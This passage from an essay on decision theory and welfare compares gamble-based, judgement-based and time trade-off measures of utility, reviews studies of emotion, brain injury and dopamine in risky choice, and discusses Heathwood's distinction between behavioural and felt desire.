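Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker tested whether gambles and judgements agree once we allow for probability weighting. They interviewed 50 students individually at the economics department of the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, and dropped three who gave erratic answers. The students received 150 francs (about $25) for taking part, but the sums in the questions were hypothetical and much larger.

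The main gambling task, the tradeoff method, avoids the need to know anyone's decision weights. A student compares two gambles. One gives a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The other gives a one-third chance of some larger prize and otherwise only 1,000. The researchers adjust the larger prize until the student finds the gambles equally good, which happened at 8,048 francs on average. They then put the student's own answer in place of the 5,000 and look for the next prize up, and so on for six steps. If *t*₀ is the 5,000 francs and *t*₁ is the student's answer, indifference means that

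*π*(⅓)[*u*(*t*₁) − *u*(*t*₀)] = (1 − *π*(⅓))[*u*(2,000) − *u*(1,000)]

The student always gives up the same 1,000 francs at the same odds, so the right-hand side is the same in every round. Each increase in the prize must therefore add the same utility, whatever weight the student gives to a one-third chance.

The researchers measured the judgements without gambles. They took the student's first step, from 5,000 to about 8,000 francs, and asked which sum would be as great an improvement on 8,000 as 8,000 was on 5,000. They continued this way until they again had six steps.

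| Utility on a scale from 0 to 1 | Average sum from gambles (francs) | Average sum from judgements (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.17 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the gambles) |
| 0.33 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 0.50 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 0.67 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 0.83 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant, but the judged sums are higher at every step where they could differ, and about an eighth higher by the last step. The students' answers varied so much that a test on 47 people could have missed a modest difference.

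The match might also arise because the students used the same rule of thumb in both tasks. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students in the gambling task weigh a step up in the prize against a fixed disadvantage, so they may be comparing the sizes of the steps in both tasks. To check, the researchers gave 34 of the students a more traditional task, in which they named the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a gamble between their own top prize and 5,000 francs.

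With a one-third chance of the top prize, they named 10,011 francs on average. Under expected utility, this sum should have a utility of 0.33, and it isn't significantly different from the 11,002 francs in the table. With a two-thirds chance they named 13,329 francs, which should have a utility of 0.67. The tradeoff method puts that utility at about 18,000 francs, and the difference is highly significant. The researchers then replaced the two-thirds probability with its typical decision weight, 0.51. The tradeoff method puts a utility of 0.5 at about 14,200 francs, and the difference between the methods was no longer significant.

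The researchers took the figure of 0.51 from earlier studies and applied it to every student. They also relied on those studies when they left the one-third chance uncorrected. This makes the result less secure than if they had measured each student's weights, but they didn't choose the correction to fit their own data. The comparison between the tradeoff method and the judgements doesn't depend on the correction. But all of these results are about averages. When Abdellaoui and colleagues analysed students individually, the answers were too noisy to give significant results, so the experiment doesn't show whether a particular student's gambles and judgements matched.

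If the averages are a good guide, *f* is close to a straight line once *π* accounts for people's attitude to risk. Smidts's farmers are hard to reconcile with this. Typical decision weights make people look cautious about any chance above one third, but most of the farmers looked bold. For gambles at even odds or better, correcting for typical weights would make the farmers look even bolder and widen the gap.

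In an earlier experiment, correcting for probability weighting was also not enough to make the two measures agree. *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities* (Stalmeier and Bezembinder, 1999) compared gambles with judgements of difference for health outcomes, described as the share of one's time spent with migraine. For eight people, the two still disagreed strongly after a correction for decision weights. Stalmeier and Bezembinder suspected that one task led people to think about gains and the other about losses. When they made the two tasks alike in this respect, the utilities of seven people coincided. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite the study as support for their own finding, and the final result does support it, although a test with seven people could have detected only a very large difference.

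### Three ways to value an illness

Health economists compare treatments by multiplying the years a patient gains by the quality of those years, so they need a number for how good it is to live with an illness. On this scale, full health is 1 and death is 0. Economists have three common ways to find the number for an illness such as severe asthma.

The standard gamble is the lottery method with full health and death as its fixed points. The patient says how likely a cure would have to be for her to take a treatment that otherwise kills immediately. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, this was the gold standard for years.

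The time trade-off involves no risk. The patient says how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period, often ten years, with asthma. Someone who considers six healthy years as good as ten with asthma gives asthma a utility of 0.6. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, Hungarian patients answered a question like this and could give up time in steps as small as six months.

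The rating scale, or visual analogue scale, involves no choice. The same Hungarian patients marked a point on a line from 0, the worst health they could imagine, to 100, the best.

Suppose a patient rates life with asthma at 60 out of 100 and would accept six healthy years instead of ten with asthma, but won't take a treatment that could kill her unless it has a 75% chance of curing her. Her rating and trade-off value a year with asthma at 0.6 of a healthy year, while her gamble values it at 0.75. Curing her for ten years is then worth four years of full health by the first figure but only two and a half by the second. A health service that used the standard gamble would be less willing to pay for her cure because she is unwilling to risk death.

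Real patients often answer like this. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients with oesophageal cancer used both ratings and gambles to value health states that might follow surgery. Of these states, they put freedom from disease highest and an inoperable tumour lowest on both measures. But their average rating was lower than their average gamble answer for every state.

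The patient's 75% is as ambiguous as Mara's 70%. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (2022) points out that someone who accepts only a small risk of death may value their health highly or be very afraid of death.

### Bleichrodt's explanation

Economists used to explain the gap between gambles and time trade-offs by saying that people care less about later years than about earlier ones. If the patient does, six healthy years are worth more to her than 60% of ten. For example, if the value of *T* years in a given state of health is proportional to *T*^0.8, six years are worth 66% of ten, so the asthma's utility should be 0.66 rather than the 0.6 that the time trade-off gives. Caring less about later years doesn't bias the standard gamble, because the patient lives equally long with asthma or with a successful cure.

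Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, accepts this account but thinks it leaves out three other causes, one of which is probability weighting. Most people's answers to the standard gamble are well above one third, and people typically underweight probabilities in that range. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the patient's 0.75 should be 0.57.

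Another cause is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. The patient sees living with asthma as her starting point, so death is a loss and she demands better odds before she risks it. Loss aversion also makes her unwilling to give up years for better health in the time trade-off, so the asthma's utility comes out too high. If the researcher instead started her at six years of full health and asked how many years with asthma would make up for losing it, she would demand more years, and the utility would come out too low.

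The last cause is scale compatibility, which means that people give more weight to the quantity in which they state their answer. In the time trade-off they answer in years, so they give more weight to years and give up fewer of them. In the standard gamble they answer in probabilities, and the effect depends on which probability they have in mind. The treatment becomes less attractive if they think about the chance of death or the certainty of staying as they are, and more attractive if they think about the chance of a cure.

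| Cause | Effect on standard gamble utilities | Effect on time trade-off utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Later years matter less | None | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | None |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Either way | Too high |

Bleichrodt's account explains why gambles give higher utilities than trade-offs. It can also explain why, as several studies tentatively suggest, time trade-off utilities fit people's preferences about health better than gamble utilities do. The older account can't explain this, because if people maximised expected utility, the standard gamble would fit at least as well. Unlike the time trade-off, it makes no assumption about how the value of life depends on its length. On Bleichrodt's account, the errors in the time trade-off go in opposite directions and may roughly cancel, while those in the standard gamble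 mostly add up. If so, correcting the time trade-off only for people's lower concern about later years would make it less accurate.

Bleichrodt offered no new data. The account gives the direction of each error but not its size, and the two errors may cancel out in one study but not in another.

### Comparing averages across studies

In *Health Utility Bias*, Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010) compared the three methods using 27 studies in which the same people had valued the same hypothetical health states by a rating scale and by at least one of the other two methods.

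Doctor and colleagues used the ratings as a benchmark, even though ratings shift easily with context. People who rate only middling health states spread their answers over the whole scale. In one experiment, one group rated the size of the number 9 higher than another group rated the size of 221, presumably because 9 is large for a one-digit number and 221 is small for a three-digit one. Doctor and colleagues argue that such errors raise ratings in some studies and lower them in others, so they should fade when many studies are combined. The errors on Bleichrodt's list push in the same direction each time, so they should remain.

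They calculated effect sizes by dividing the average difference between two methods by the standard deviation of that difference across people.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale minus time trade-off | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| Rating scale minus standard gamble | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.19 |
| The same, with gambles corrected for probability weighting | −0.09 | −0.13 to −0.05 |
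| The same, with gambles also corrected for loss aversion and framing | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Ratings and time trade-offs agree on average without correction. Gambles give higher figures than ratings. Correcting for decision weights removes more than half of the difference, and the full correction removes all of it. Like Abdellaoui and colleagues, they took their corrections from earlier work, so they could not have tuned them to close the gap.

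The full correction is drastic, however. It turns an answer of 0.70 into 0.42 and one of 0.50 into 0.29, and it would put both Mara and Theo below the 0.5 they reported. Part of it adjusts for loss aversion in choices about health, and that adjustment may not be appropriate for a choice between holidays. Doctor and colleagues also applied the correction to each study's average answer, which generally gives a different result from correcting each person's answer and then averaging.

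They also assume that all three methods should give the same utility, so they treat agreement as a sign that the corrections work. Someone who thinks that gambles and ratings measure different things could reply that the corrections remove whatever makes gambles different. If ratings contain an undiscovered error that persists across studies, which Doctor and colleagues acknowledge is possible, matching the ratings would not show that the corrections work.

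Two measures can also agree on average without agreeing for each person. To calculate their effect sizes, Doctor and colleagues needed the correlation between a person's ratings of different health states and the same person's gamble answers. The two studies they relied on found average correlations of 0.16 and 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. For ratings and time trade-offs, the figures were 0.23 and 0.25. So which illnesses someone rates as worse is a surprisingly poor guide to the risks that person would take to be rid of them. Noise in people's answers probably explains some of this mismatch, but real differences between the measures could explain much of the rest.

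More recent work measures the distortions in respondents' choices instead of borrowing corrections from other studies. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) measured probability weighting, loss aversion and the value of additional years of life alongside people's answers to the standard gamble and the time trade-off. The two methods gave significantly different values for all three health states in the study, and after correction the differences were no longer significant. This is better evidence that the distortions are real than a correction from a published table. But both methods rely on choices, so the study shows only that people's choices about risk and time can be made consistent with each other, not that either matches how much people would say they want to be well.

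Researchers also disagree about whether time trade-off values need correcting. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, started from the suggestion that these values are too high, and measured loss aversion and discounting in 150 members of the public to correct them. If the values are too high, their agreement with ratings in Doctor and colleagues' data can't be due to errors that cancel out.

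### Whose number is the corrected one?

The corrections matter when someone uses the corrected utility to choose for the patient. Suppose a surgeon can offer her an operation with a 65% chance of a cure and a 35% chance of death. Her corrected utility for living with asthma is 0.57. If the surgeon uses the ordinary expected utility formula, the operation is worth 0.65, which is more than 0.57, so she should have it. But she has said that she wouldn't accept a chance of a cure below 75%.

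Bleichrodt considers probability weighting a bias and thinks advice about what to do should be free of it. If the patient would agree on reflection that she had given the 65% chance too little weight, the surgeon has corrected a mistake. On Buchak's theory, she could refuse without making a mistake. In that case 0.57 may correctly measure how much she wants to go on living with asthma rather than die, but the surgeon would still be wrong to choose by that number alone. The experiments can't show which view is right, because both fit the same answers.

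In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) raises a different doubt about corrected preferences. She grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people maximise expected utility. But real people often choose inconsistently because their desires are vague or unsettled. Someone might prefer a small flat near work one day and a large flat near the woods the next, because they have never settled how much a short commute matters to them. Rationality may require them to settle this, but that doesn't mean there is one right way to do so. Until they do, there may be no fact about which flat is better by their own standards.

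The asthma patient may be in the same position. She may have had only a rough idea that life with asthma is a good deal better than death and a good deal worse than full health. If so, her answers of 0.6 in one task and 0.75 in another don't distort a true value, because she never had one. A correction can still turn the 0.75 into 0.57, and the close match with 0.6 will then seem to reveal her true value. Doctor and colleagues took their full correction from 2001 work by Bleichrodt and others, which Thoma counts among the most sophisticated attempts to recover people's true preferences. Thoma's objection applies to that work even if its account of the distortions is correct.

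### Judgements and feelings

Even if people's gambles matched their judgements perfectly, we would not have measured felt desire. A student in Cachan who says that going from 8,000 to 11,000 francs is as great an improvement as going from 5,000 to 8,000 has probably thought about what the money could buy, without necessarily feeling any desire for it. The patient who puts her asthma at 60 may be remembering how breathlessness feels or thinking of the work and travel her asthma prevents, and the researcher can't tell which from her mark on the line.

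Similarly, Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, could favour quitting in his ratings, gambles and trade-offs while still craving a cigarette more strongly than he feels any desire to quit.

In 1994 Kahneman argued that economists should also study "experienced" utility, especially where people's choices are inconsistent. For Mara, this would mean measuring how strongly she longs for each summer as she looks forward to it, and how much she enjoys it when it comes. We can't infer either from her report of 0.5, because she could sincerely judge that the lake is halfway between home and travelling and still daydream about the lake rather than travelling.

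## Can emotions change choices without changing what is wanted?

Suppose Mara takes a pill for her nerves before she answers her friend. She now gives up the lake for a 55% chance of travelling, although she used to require 70%. The lottery method would lower the lake's utility from 0.7 to 0.55, as if she wanted it less. But she may want the lake as much as before and be less afraid of losing it. Researchers have looked for cases like this in people whose emotions have changed because of a brain injury or a drug.

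### Feelings before and after the result

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes two ways emotion can enter a risky choice. Anticipated emotions are those a person expects to feel once she knows the result, such as Mara's disappointment if she loses the gamble. Anticipatory emotions are those she feels while deciding, such as dread at the thought of the draw.

Anticipated emotions fit into ordinary decision theory as part of the outcome, as we saw with Mara's disappointment. The psychologist Alice Isen and her colleagues put people in a good mood, for example by giving them a small bag of sweets. These people were more optimistic than others about winning a lottery but much less willing to gamble. Isen's explanation was that losing might have spoiled their mood, which would mean the sweets had changed what they had to lose.

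Dread felt while deciding is harder to account for. Mara has already felt it by the time she answers, whichever option she takes, so it isn't simply a drawback of accepting the gamble. It can still push her towards the lake. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when feelings like this conflict with a person's own judgement of a risk, the person often acts on the feelings. Such conflicts arise because fear depends heavily on how vividly someone can picture a bad result, and very little on how probable it is. Many people are terrified of plane crashes they know are very unlikely, but drive to the airport without worrying.

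Dread is itself a felt desire, but Mara dreads the gamble, not any of the three summers. The pill could therefore change her choice by removing her aversion to the gamble, without changing her desire for the lake.

Research on anxious people gives this idea some support. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman in which more anxious people chose safer options for themselves but not for a hypothetical other person. If anxiety had made the risky options look worse, it should have made people cautious on someone else's behalf too. *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* (Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues, 2024) found that both kinds of emotion helped explain choices between sure amounts and gambles, and that anticipatory emotions explained more. But these are statistical links, and anxious people may differ from calm people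 in what they want.

### The Iowa gambling task

Studies of patients with brain injuries test this more directly. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues published a study of a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw cards from four decks to win as much play money as they can. Two decks pay $100 a card and the other two pay $50. The $100 decks contain occasional penalties so large that anyone who keeps drawing from them loses money overall. Players have to discover this as they play.

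Healthy players and patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, began by trying every deck. Both groups avoided the $100 decks right after a penalty, but the patients went back sooner and often went bankrupt. The researchers also measured sweating and found that healthy players, once they had some experience of the game, sweated slightly more just before drawing from a risky deck, while the patients didn't.

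Loewenstein and colleagues think the patients wanted what the healthy players wanted but felt no fear as they reached for the card. If the patients had minded losing less, their choices would have suited what they wanted. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt this because the patients understood the game, said they wanted very much to win and avoided a deck for a few turns after it had cost them money.

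The evidence for that reading is indirect, because saying that one wants to win expresses a judgement and sweating is a bodily response, so neither directly shows what a player feels. The injury may also have harmed something other than emotion, as Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge. The $100 decks look best until the penalties arrive, so a player who is slow to give up a first impression would also keep choosing them.

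### The same patients in a different game

If a lack of fear explains the patients' losses, they should do well in a game that rewards taking risks. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, tested this with 15 patients who had damage to brain areas involved in emotion, all of whom had done badly on the Iowa task. The comparison groups were 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

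Each person started with $20, which they would receive as a gift certificate, and played 20 rounds. In each round they could keep a dollar or invest it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so investing a dollar returned $1.25 on average. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

| | Damage to emotion areas | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
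|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 60.7% | 57.6% |
| Rounds after a win | 84.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Rounds after a loss | 85.2% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $20.07 | $22.80 |

The final sums overstate the patients' advantage. Each investment added 25 cents on average, so with average luck their extra investments would have earned them about $1.30 more than the healthy group. The actual gap was $2.90, and most of it came from luck with the coin. The investment rates are better evidence because they depend less on luck.

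The most telling result for the lottery method is that healthy players refused the coin toss about 38% of the time after a win but about 60% after a loss. If we put losing the dollar at 0 and receiving $2.50 at 1, anyone who refuses the toss must put keeping the dollar at 0.5 or more. An observer who relied on these choices would conclude that a dollar often becomes more valuable to people when they have just lost one. It is hard to believe that a dollar's difference in a gift certificate of about $20 changes what a person wants that much.

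Fear is a better explanation, but not the only one. Some players may have begun to suspect that the coin was against them, which would be a mistake about the odds. Shiv and colleagues didn't measure what anyone felt during the game, so we have to infer the missing emotion from the location of the patients' brain damage. The patient group was also small and mixed. Eight patients had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, four to areas that register the state of the body, and three to the amygdala, which helps process threats. All three subgroups invested more than the healthy players, but we can't conclude much from three or four patients alone.

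### Why less emotion helps in one game and harms in the other

In the Iowa task, a penalty is useful evidence about the deck it came from. A player who feels uneasy about that deck will avoid it, even before working out that it loses money overall. In the investment game, the player already knows the odds, so a loss provides no new information and the unease that follows it only discourages a good bet.

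The two tasks also differ in their average payoffs, which favor caution in the Iowa task and boldness in the investment game. Loewenstein and colleagues had pointed out that if the risky Iowa decks paid more on average, the patients should beat healthy players. Shiv and colleagues made the risky choice pay more and also told players the odds, so their experiment can't show how much each change mattered. They suggest that emotion may play a different part when people know the odds than when they don't.

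Doing well in either game therefore isn't evidence of wanting money more. A player can lose because she is too frightened to take good bets or not frightened enough to avoid bad ones.

### Loss aversion after damage to the amygdala

Most people would refuse a gamble with an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $150, although its average payoff is $25. Loss aversion can explain the refusal. If losses count twice as much as gains, the gamble is worth (0.5 × 200) − (0.5 × 2 × 150), or −$50.

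De Martino and colleagues (2010), in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, offered gambles with possible gains and losses to two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Both still responded normally to a gamble's average payoff and risk, but showed far less loss aversion than similar people without the damage.

This seems to be a clear case of emotion changing choices while the desire for money stays the same. But the damage could also have changed what the two people wanted, by making the loss of money matter less to them. Their choices fit both descriptions, as Mara's gambles did. To tell which is right, we would need to know how bad losing money was for them when they weren't gambling.

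Loss aversion may not depend on feeling fear either. De Martino and colleagues suggest that the amygdala produces loss aversion by inhibiting actions that could turn out badly, which could happen without the person feeling anything. In 2011, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues noted in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* that clinicians had the impression that patients with amygdala damage feel less fear, but that nobody had investigated this systematically.

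Other evidence on the amygdala is mixed. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010) reports on two people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that had destroyed their amygdalae. The two gambled more than healthy people, but wording a choice in terms of gains or losses still affected them in the usual way. Talmi and colleagues warn that the disease may not be a pure test of losing the amygdala. *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* (Canessa and Motterlini, 2013) describes an earlier brain-imaging study in which differences in loss aversion were unrelated to amygdala activity. Canessa and Motterlini contrast it with a study in which people who deliberately regulated their emotions became less loss-averse and showed a weaker amygdala response to losses.

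That last finding is valuable because the participants had healthy brains, so collateral brain damage can't explain it. But both descriptions still fit it. Someone who calms down before choosing may fear the gamble less, or may have persuaded herself that losing isn't so bad.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Emotions other than fear could also distort a choice. A person might feel drawn to a gamble, or to anything else, out of proportion to the pleasure it brings. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call this pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". They use quotation marks because the pull can occur without conscious desire. It also differs from a considered judgement that something is worth having.

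Most neuroscientists in the 1980s believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed it too, until experiments with rats changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can measure "liking" from a rat's facial expressions.

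Drugs that block dopamine didn't change rats' reactions to sugar. In another experiment, researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum, a part of the brain. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing any other reward, but they licked their lips as usual when a sweet solution was put into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more pleasure in it.

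These experiments separate pursuing a reward from reacting to its taste, but they can't show whether a rat consciously enjoys the taste or feels a longing for the food it pursues. Evidence from people helps with the question about enjoyment. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, and Robinson and Berridge report that patients gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards. Other experiments found that suppressing dopamine lowered people's reported wanting but not their reported liking.

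Restoring dopamine can also bring back motivation. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* describes KD, an apathetic patient with damage to a structure deep in the brain. After a single dose of L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, he moved his eyes faster towards the side that earned a reward than towards the other. He was only one patient, and the speed of his eye movements doesn't show whether he felt any desire.

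Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, says that "wanting" and "liking" only appear to be separate. In his theory, genes or learning make something a goal, which explains both why an animal works to get it and why getting it produces an emotion. He thinks it would be wasteful for evolution to specify goals twice. He treats Berridge's "wanting" as a learned tendency to approach things associated with a reward. If he is right, the experiments show that this tendency can be separated from pleasure, but not that desire in general can.

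### Gambling and happiness under L-DOPA

*Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2015) measured gambling and happiness in the same experiment. Thirty healthy adults took L-DOPA on one visit and a placebo on the other. On each visit they made 300 choices between a sure amount and a gamble at even odds, and every few choices they answered "How happy are you at this moment?"

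The Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015) summarises the results. On L-DOPA, people gambled more often when they could win a larger reward instead of taking a small one, regardless of how much larger it was. They didn't gamble more to avoid losses. Large rewards made them happier than small ones on the placebo, but on L-DOPA small rewards made them just as happy as large ones.

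These changes in happiness can't easily explain the extra gambling. Someone who would be as happy with a small reward as with a large one has less reason to risk the small one. If people had chosen by how happy each result would make them, the drug should have made them more cautious. Rutledge and colleagues found that a model in which the drug strengthened an automatic pull towards possible rewards fitted the choices better than one in which it changed people's attitude to risk.

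The happiness results also complicate the claim that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure, because the drug made people feel happier after some rewards. But how happy someone feels after a gamble depends a good deal on whether the result beat their expectations, so this may not be the kind of pleasure that Berridge measured with sugar.

A follow-up study, *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity* (Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), separated a general tendency to gamble from a tendency that depends on the amounts at stake. L-DOPA increased only the general tendency, as if the drug added a fixed bonus to any gamble.

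Suppose Theo takes the drug and the bonus is 0.1. The lake is still worth 0.5 to him, but he now swaps it for a 40% chance of travelling, since 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The lottery method would wrongly lower the lake's measured value to 0.4. As with Mara's dread of gambling, we can avoid the error by comparing gambles only with gambles, because both options then get the bonus and it cancels out.

We can therefore sometimes trace a change in choices to the gambling itself rather than to the outcomes, but only if the bonus is the same for both gambles. Fear that grows with the chance of losing, for example, would not cancel out.

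### Gambling in Parkinson's disease

Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively after they start treatment, especially with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a March 2026 review by Scanferla and Djamshidian, puts gambling disorder at between 2.2% and 7% of patients. Other patients shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026) cites a large study in which 17% of patients on dopamine agonists had such a problem, and another in which more than half had one at some point within five years. Patients often hide these problems or don't recognise them, so the true figures may be higher.

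One explanation is incentive sensitisation, Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. Repeated exposure to a drug makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to cues, so that "wanting" grows while "liking" stays the same or declines. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that patients with these disorders release more dopamine in response to such cues. Another explanation is that people gamble because ordinary wins no longer satisfy them. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity* (2008), Riba, Krämer and colleagues gave healthy volunteers the dopamine agonist pramipexole. The volunteers chose riskier lotteries, and the reward areas of their brains responded less to unexpected large wins. Riba and colleagues propose that patients gamble for higher rewards to overcome this weak response.

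On the first explanation, the drug changes how strongly cues pull on the patient. On the second, it changes what the patient gets from winning, and larger wins may become more attractive for that reason. The evidence doesn't show which is right, and both could be true of one patient at different times. *Non-Motor Symptoms* (2025) suggests that joy may help to start the behaviour and that habit and compulsion may keep it going. It also notes that some untreated patients develop these disorders, so the drugs can't be the whole cause.

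### When choice, pleasure and felt desire come apart

The clearest case of choice without pleasure is punding, another disorder in patients treated for Parkinson's. Patients with punding may spend hours sorting objects or taking them apart. Scanferla and Djamshidian write that they often find this unrewarding but become anxious or annoyed when interrupted. People with addictions can also keep taking a drug they no longer expect to enjoy much.

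These two cases show that pleasure is a poor measure of felt desire, not that felt desire is absent. Someone who gets little pleasure from a drug may still crave it intensely, and a patient who is upset at having to stop sorting seems to feel some pull to go on.

If motivational pull can occur without conscious feeling, a person could be motivated to pursue something without feeling any desire for it. Robinson and Berridge's main example is an experiment in which cocaine users could press two buttons. One delivered a salt solution and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any noticeable effect. The users said that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they had pressed them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, but wouldn't work for an actual placebo.

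Robinson and Berridge conclude that the users "wanted" the drug without consciously desiring what they chose. But cocaine users in a cocaine experiment may well have been craving it. Not knowing which button delivered the drug is different from feeling no desire for it. Another of Robinson and Berridge's examples has the same limitation. Happy or angry faces, flashed too briefly for people to notice, changed how much they wanted a drink. People were unaware of what had influenced them, but they may still have felt the desire for the drink. Motivation without any feeling remains possible, but these experiments don't clearly establish it. The next section considers whether it would matter for welfare.

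Felt desire without action is much easier to find. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit rise in measures of cues and craving more than doubled the odds of later drug use. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of using a drug on an ordinary day. Doubling the odds raises the chance to about 18%, so they would still not use it on most days when the craving is stronger. Similarly, a frightened passenger who boards a plane feels a desire to avoid the flight but doesn't act on it. We would learn nothing about the craving or the fear by watching what these people did, although each may be among the strongest desires the person felt that day.

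## Does welfare depend on what is chosen or on what is felt?

A frightened passenger who boards his plane does what he chose to do rather than what he felt like doing. Whether he is better off depends partly on what welfare is. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a popular view, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. If wanting something just means being disposed to choose it, we can read people's welfare off their choices, including their choices between gambles. Some economists define welfare this way. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes a textbook in which D. M. Winch counts a person as better off if he is in a position he has chosen. Heathwood accepts the desire-satisfaction theory but thinks that being disposed to choose something is not the kind of wanting that matters for welfare.

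### Choosing what is worse for oneself

People sometimes mistakenly choose what is bad for them. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, describes someone who prefers gin to vodka and orders gin, not knowing that it is mixed with gasoline. The order is reasonable, but the drink will harm them. Someone who thinks welfare depends on choice can reply that what counts is what the person would have chosen if they had known the facts.

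That repair doesn't help when people knowingly choose what is worse for them. Heathwood quotes Robert Adams, who points out that someone may tell the truth or refuse to abase herself even if this greatly harms her and benefits nobody else. Amartya Sen called choices like this "commitment" and contrasted them with sympathy. If a stranger's pain upsets you, helping also relieves your distress, so you may gain from it. In commitment, you act because you think you should, and you expect to end up worse off than you could have been.

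Heathwood looks for a case of this kind that a desire theorist can't explain away. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You get the outcome you most prefer, but it would be absurd to call it the best one for you. A desire theorist can reply that the best outcome for you is the one that satisfies most of your desires over your whole life, and if you die you lose all the later ones.

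Heathwood's next case rules out this reply. Suppose Mara and Theo both badly want the last slice of pizza. Mara says she is full and lets Theo have it. She craves the slice all evening but never wishes she had chosen differently, because she thinks she did the right thing. She loses no later satisfactions by giving it away. If we measure her desires by her choices, she got what she most wanted, so letting Theo have the slice was best for her and wasn't a sacrifice.

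The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted only what people desire for themselves, which would exclude Mara's wish to be generous. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much. A devoted fan's life goes better when her team wins, even though her desire is about the team, not herself.

### Two senses of "want"

Heathwood looks for a better way to exclude Mara's preference, starting from an example by Justin Gosling. Gosling is longing for a walk in the country when a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He goes to see him with a sinking heart, and says afterwards that he didn't want to go at all. A listener might object that he must have wanted to go, since nobody forced him. Heathwood thinks Gosling and the listener are both right because they use "want" in different senses.

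To want something in the listener's sense, which Heathwood calls behavioural desire, is to be disposed to try to get it. People want, in this sense, to do whatever they do voluntarily, and what they want most is whatever they would choose. To want something in Gosling's sense is to be genuinely attracted to it. The person finds it appealing, is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it and tends to view it with pleasure. This desire is as strong as the attraction, and people can refuse to act on even their strongest desire of this kind.

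Genuine attraction is what we have been calling felt desire, but Heathwood warns against thinking of it as behavioural desire with a feeling added. The walk attracted Gosling in a way that visiting the acquaintance did not, and the feeling was part of how he related to the walk. Heathwood doesn't insist that felt and behavioural desire are two separate mental states. We could also say that desire is a single state that varies both in how much it influences what a person does and in how strongly it stirs them, and that either of these could be zero.

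Heathwood notes that defining the strength of a desire by hypothetical choices suggests that we can only rank desires. The lottery method gives more than a ranking, but it still relies only on choices, so Mara's 0.7 measures at best the strength of her behavioural desire for the lake.

In Heathwood's theory, only genuine attraction bears on welfare. One argument for this comes from Peter Railton, who held that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if they were rational and aware. Otherwise people could be completely alienated from their own good. Someone who wants a thing only in the behavioural sense may be alienated from it in this way.

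### Heathwood's four cases

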